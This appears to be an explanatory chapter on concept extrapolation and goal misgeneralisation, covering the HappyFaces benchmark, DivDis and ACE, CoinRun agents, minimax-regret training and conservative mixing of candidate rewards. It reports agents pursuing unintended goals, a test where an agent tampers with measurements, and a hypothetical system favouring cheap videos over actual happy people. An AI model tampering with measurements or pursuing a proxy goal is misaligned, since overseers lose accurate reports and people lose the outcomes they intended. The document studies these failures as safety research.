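An accuracy of 0.75 on this test is close to chance, because half of the test images are mixed. A classifier that has learned anything from the labels gets the matching half right, and guessing on the mixed half adds another quarter. Two classifiers that both rely on the word also average 0.75, since they score 1 on the word and 0.5 on the expression. The company's method reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent and averaged 0.903 over the range of mix rates.

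One commenter on the benchmark proposed a simple method. Software could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled images to identify the two in which face and word match. It could then give the two mixed clusters opposite labels, and the two ways of doing so would produce the two classifiers. This would work if the clusters were clear, but the mixed clusters can also be given the same label. Labelling both "happy" gives the rule "a smile or the word HAPPY", and labelling both "sad" gives "a smile and the word HAPPY". Together, the four possible labellings give the same four functions that fitted the photographs of cows on grass. The benchmark requires only two of them because its designers had those two in mind.

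In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that treating the task as a choice between two models is a human judgement about which features matter. In his example, each image has one digit above another, and the labelled images show either two 0s or two 1s. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the left curve of the upper 0 also predicts the label, as do hundreds of other fragments. If the unlabelled images pair a 0 with a 1, the useful alternatives are the top and bottom digits. If they join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, the useful alternatives are the left and right halves. The unlabelled images therefore help determine which rules the software generates.

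### Disagreeing only on some images

DivDis works best on HappyFaces when the mix rate is about 50 per cent, because it penalises classifiers whose predictions share information. Suppose the mix rate is 10 per cent, with equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling faces and equal numbers of each word. A perfect expression classifier and a perfect word classifier would then agree on 90 per cent of the unlabelled images and have 0.53 bits of mutual information. DivDis would penalise them for this, even though they are the two classifiers the engineers want. At a mix rate of 50 per cent, they share no information and the penalty disappears.

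*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids this problem. Users of ACE, short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation", specify a minimum mix rate, and training makes the heads disagree only on that share of the unlabelled images.

Suppose one head gives a face a 0.7 probability of being happy and the other gives it 0.4. The probability that the first answers "happy" and the second "sad" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The software calculates both figures for every unlabelled image. With 1,000 images and a minimum mix rate of 10 per cent, it takes the 50 images with the highest figure in each direction and trains the heads to disagree more confidently about only those 100.

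Training also tends to move each head's boundary into regions with few images. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts have their boundaries there too. This is plausible for cows and camels, since hardly any photographs show something in between, but less plausible for concepts with many borderline cases.

The researchers compared methods on six datasets in which two concepts always coincided in the labelled data. With the minimum set at 10 per cent, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 10 per cent. With the minimum set at 50 per cent, it did best at mix rates of 50 per cent or more but poorly below that, because it forced the heads to disagree about images on which the two concepts agreed. The researchers used labelled test data to decide which concept to score each head against, so these results measure how well the software generates the alternatives, not how well anyone chooses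 between them.

A further test resembles the case of the carbon dioxide sensors, in which a system could change the readings without changing the air. The labelled data came from a setting where measurements were always accurate, so "the outcome was good" and "the measurements looked good" both fitted the labels. The unlabelled data included cases where an agent had tampered with the measurements. The researchers knew that the agent tampered only when the real outcome was bad, so they could choose the rule that answered "bad" where the two rules disagreed, without asking anyone about a particular case. The method that scored highest on both datasets looked for direct evidence of tampering, and ACE came within a percentage point of it on one of them.

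### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The same ambiguity can affect an agent's goals. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts on the left and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on many computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for the coin, which was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

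They call this goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when an agent gets little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but seems to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. If it got little reward because it ran into the first obstacle, that would be a failure of capability. To make the distinction exact, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if the agent were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed pattern of behaviour without a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability above 0.999 that an agent heading for its target's old location had a goal, and about 0.07 for an agent that got stuck.

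Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for it, and more variation helped further. Variation was less effective in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner. The researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, but the agents still used the location as a guide until that region was quite large.

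An agent that ignores the coin could be moving right or heading for the wall at the end. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the training system also included a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. "Coin", "right" and "wall" had coincided throughout training, but the agent had come to follow "right" while the critic followed "wall".

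In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers later gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines rather than yellow things, and the reward during training did not distinguish between the two.

### One bit of human feedback

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied an earlier version of ACE to the game of the same name. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. An ACE agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving rewards. It moved mainly to the right and saved images from its first 50 steps. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand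 end and one for getting the coin.

One agent, which the researchers call prudent, maximised the average of the two candidate rewards. For the other agent, a person could look at two images, each scoring highly under one candidate, and pick the one that showed success, which supplies one bit of information. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, with the chosen candidate as its reward. The table gives the results on 50,000 test levels.

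| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one bit of feedback | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55.50 per cent of levels, because the coin is often in its way. Armstrong and colleagues therefore measure improvement from that baseline. The feedback agent gained 16.20 points, over four times the standard agent's 3.63. In absolute terms, it got the coin about 1.2 times as often as the standard agent, and still missed it in more than a quarter of the levels.

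The comparison also favours ACE because its agent trained in levels with moved coins and the standard agent didn't, so some of the gain could come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain all of it, since in one level the ACE agent turned back for a coin behind it while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. But the paper gives only one figure per agent, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary with the random seed.

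The 2023 paper describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it found the two rewards. The 2025 version is public, but it covers classifiers of images and text. The CoinRun result is therefore encouraging, but it comes from one game with two clear alternatives and doesn't show that the method would find the right alternatives in a more complex setting.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) take another approach to the same problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. An agent's regret in a level is the difference between the most reward it could have got and the reward it gets. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner has an average regret of at most 0.001, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average reward may well produce such an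 agent. In minimax-regret training, a second program keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Here it would keep choosing mazes with the cheese outside the corner until the agent learned to go to the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible score on this stricter test is also within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, current versions of the method reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always remove it. The proof assumes that the designers can train the agent in levels where the goals conflict and that the reward there is reliable, so somebody must already have decided that the cheese matters and the corner doesn't. ACE is meant for cases where the training rewards leave that decision open.

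### Acting without an answer

The prudent CoinRun agent could avoid choosing between its two goals because it could pick up the coin and then carry on to the end of the level. When goals compete for the same resources, averaging them can go badly wrong.

Suppose a system learned from videos of happy people. One candidate reward, R₁, measures how many people are happy, and the other, R₂, measures how many videos of happy people exist. The system has 100 units of resources. Each unit used on people adds 1 to R₁, while each unit used on videos adds 10 to R₂ because videos take fewer resources to make. If the system maximizes the average of the two rewards, it uses all 100 units on videos.

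In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the candidates instead. The system then maximises

log R₁ + log R₂ = log h + log 10 + log(100 − h),

which is highest at h = 50. The low cost of videos adds only the constant log 10 and doesn't affect the choice. Logarithms also fall without limit as a reward approaches zero, so the system would not give up either goal completely. Half of its resources would go to videos that nobody wanted, but the other half would make people happy.

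The result depends on how the software divides up the candidates. If it generated nine rewards for different kinds of recording and one for happy people, and resources were divided among all ten in this way, people would get only a tenth of the resources. Someone has to decide whether the nine recording rewards count as nine candidates or one.

The method also fails when the candidates are direct opposites. Daniel Filan, who conducts the interview, imagines a system that has learned that he wants a high bank balance. The same evidence fits another candidate, that he wants a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. Once the blockchain is that long, nothing counts as good under both candidates. Armstrong accepts that the method can't combine strictly opposed values and calls the conservative mixture more a placeholder than a full method. He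 proposes ignoring such reversals unless something in the person's behaviour points to them. This is sensible, but it excludes grue-like candidates by assumption, as people do when they expect emeralds to stay green.

Caution is simpler for a classifier. The farmer's gate for sheepdogs could stay shut unless every head output "dog", and a wolf would get in only if no head had learned to exclude it. But this works only with a short list of candidate functions. If the list included every possible function that fitted the labels, some would always classify a new kind of input differently from the others, so the gate would never open for it.

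### Missing candidates and missing cases

Asking a person which rule they meant can identify the right one only if the software has generated it. Suppose a gardener wants an alarm that goes off when a cow is on the lawn, and labels photographs of cows on grass and of empty streets. The intended rule is "cow on grass". The unlabelled photographs contain all four combinations of cow and grass in equal numbers. DivDis with two heads would favour the pair "cow" and "grass" because they share no information on these photographs, whereas "cow" and "cow on grass" share about 0.31 bits.

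The software then asks about a cow on a beach. The gardener correctly says that the alarm should stay silent, so the software keeps "grass", and the alarm now goes off for every empty lawn. The gardener's answer was true but seemed to confirm the wrong rule. A second question, about an empty lawn, would show that neither head is right, but it would not produce the missing rule.

More heads make such an omission less likely. When Lee and colleagues trained 20 heads on a simple problem with points on a plane, the heads' boundaries covered the range of straight lines that fitted the labels. But each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so choosing among 20 may take five answers. The possibilities are also harder to cover for photographs, where the rules need not be straight lines. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads can satisfy the training objective by disagreeing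 over features unrelated to the intended concept.

The unlabelled data must also contain cases that separate the candidates. If the unlabelled photographs include no wild canids, "dog" and "canid" will apply to the same photographs, and the software cannot detect that the separating cases are missing. If its users have set the expected disagreement to at least 10 per cent of the photographs, it will train the heads to disagree about something else, such as the lighting.

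In the CoinRun test, moving the coin separated "coin" from "right", but "right" and "wall" still coincided because the wall was at the right-hand end of every level. Separating those two required a wall the agent could pass through. The overlap didn't matter to people who wanted the agent to get the coin. But if someone had wanted it to stop at the wall, ACE's two candidates would not have let them choose between "wall" and "right".

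### Questions that people cannot answer

An answer is also one more labelled example, so it still fits many kinds. Someone who says that a cow on a beach is a cow rules out "grass" but not "cow or camel" or "cow seen before next Monday". The answer settles the choice between the rules on the list, but everything else still depends on the assumptions that produced the list, including the network's inductive bias and the choice of unlabelled data.

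The person must also understand the question. A photograph of a smiling face marked "SAD" and a picture of a character beside a coin are both easy to interpret. It is much harder to show someone the difference between two goals that agree about everything in the near future, or between two unnamed internal features. A person who picks one of two pictures may be responding to a detail unrelated to how the candidates differ.

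Sometimes the person understands the question but has no answer. If LaPorte is right, the jade collector of 1850 would not have been able to tell whether "jade" covered jadeite, even if someone had explained the chemistry. The collector might still have answered when shown two stones, but the answer might have changed with a different stone or a different order, as with the islanders and the aeroplane. Software that treats the reply as evidence of what the collector already meant would be recording a decision that its question had prompted.
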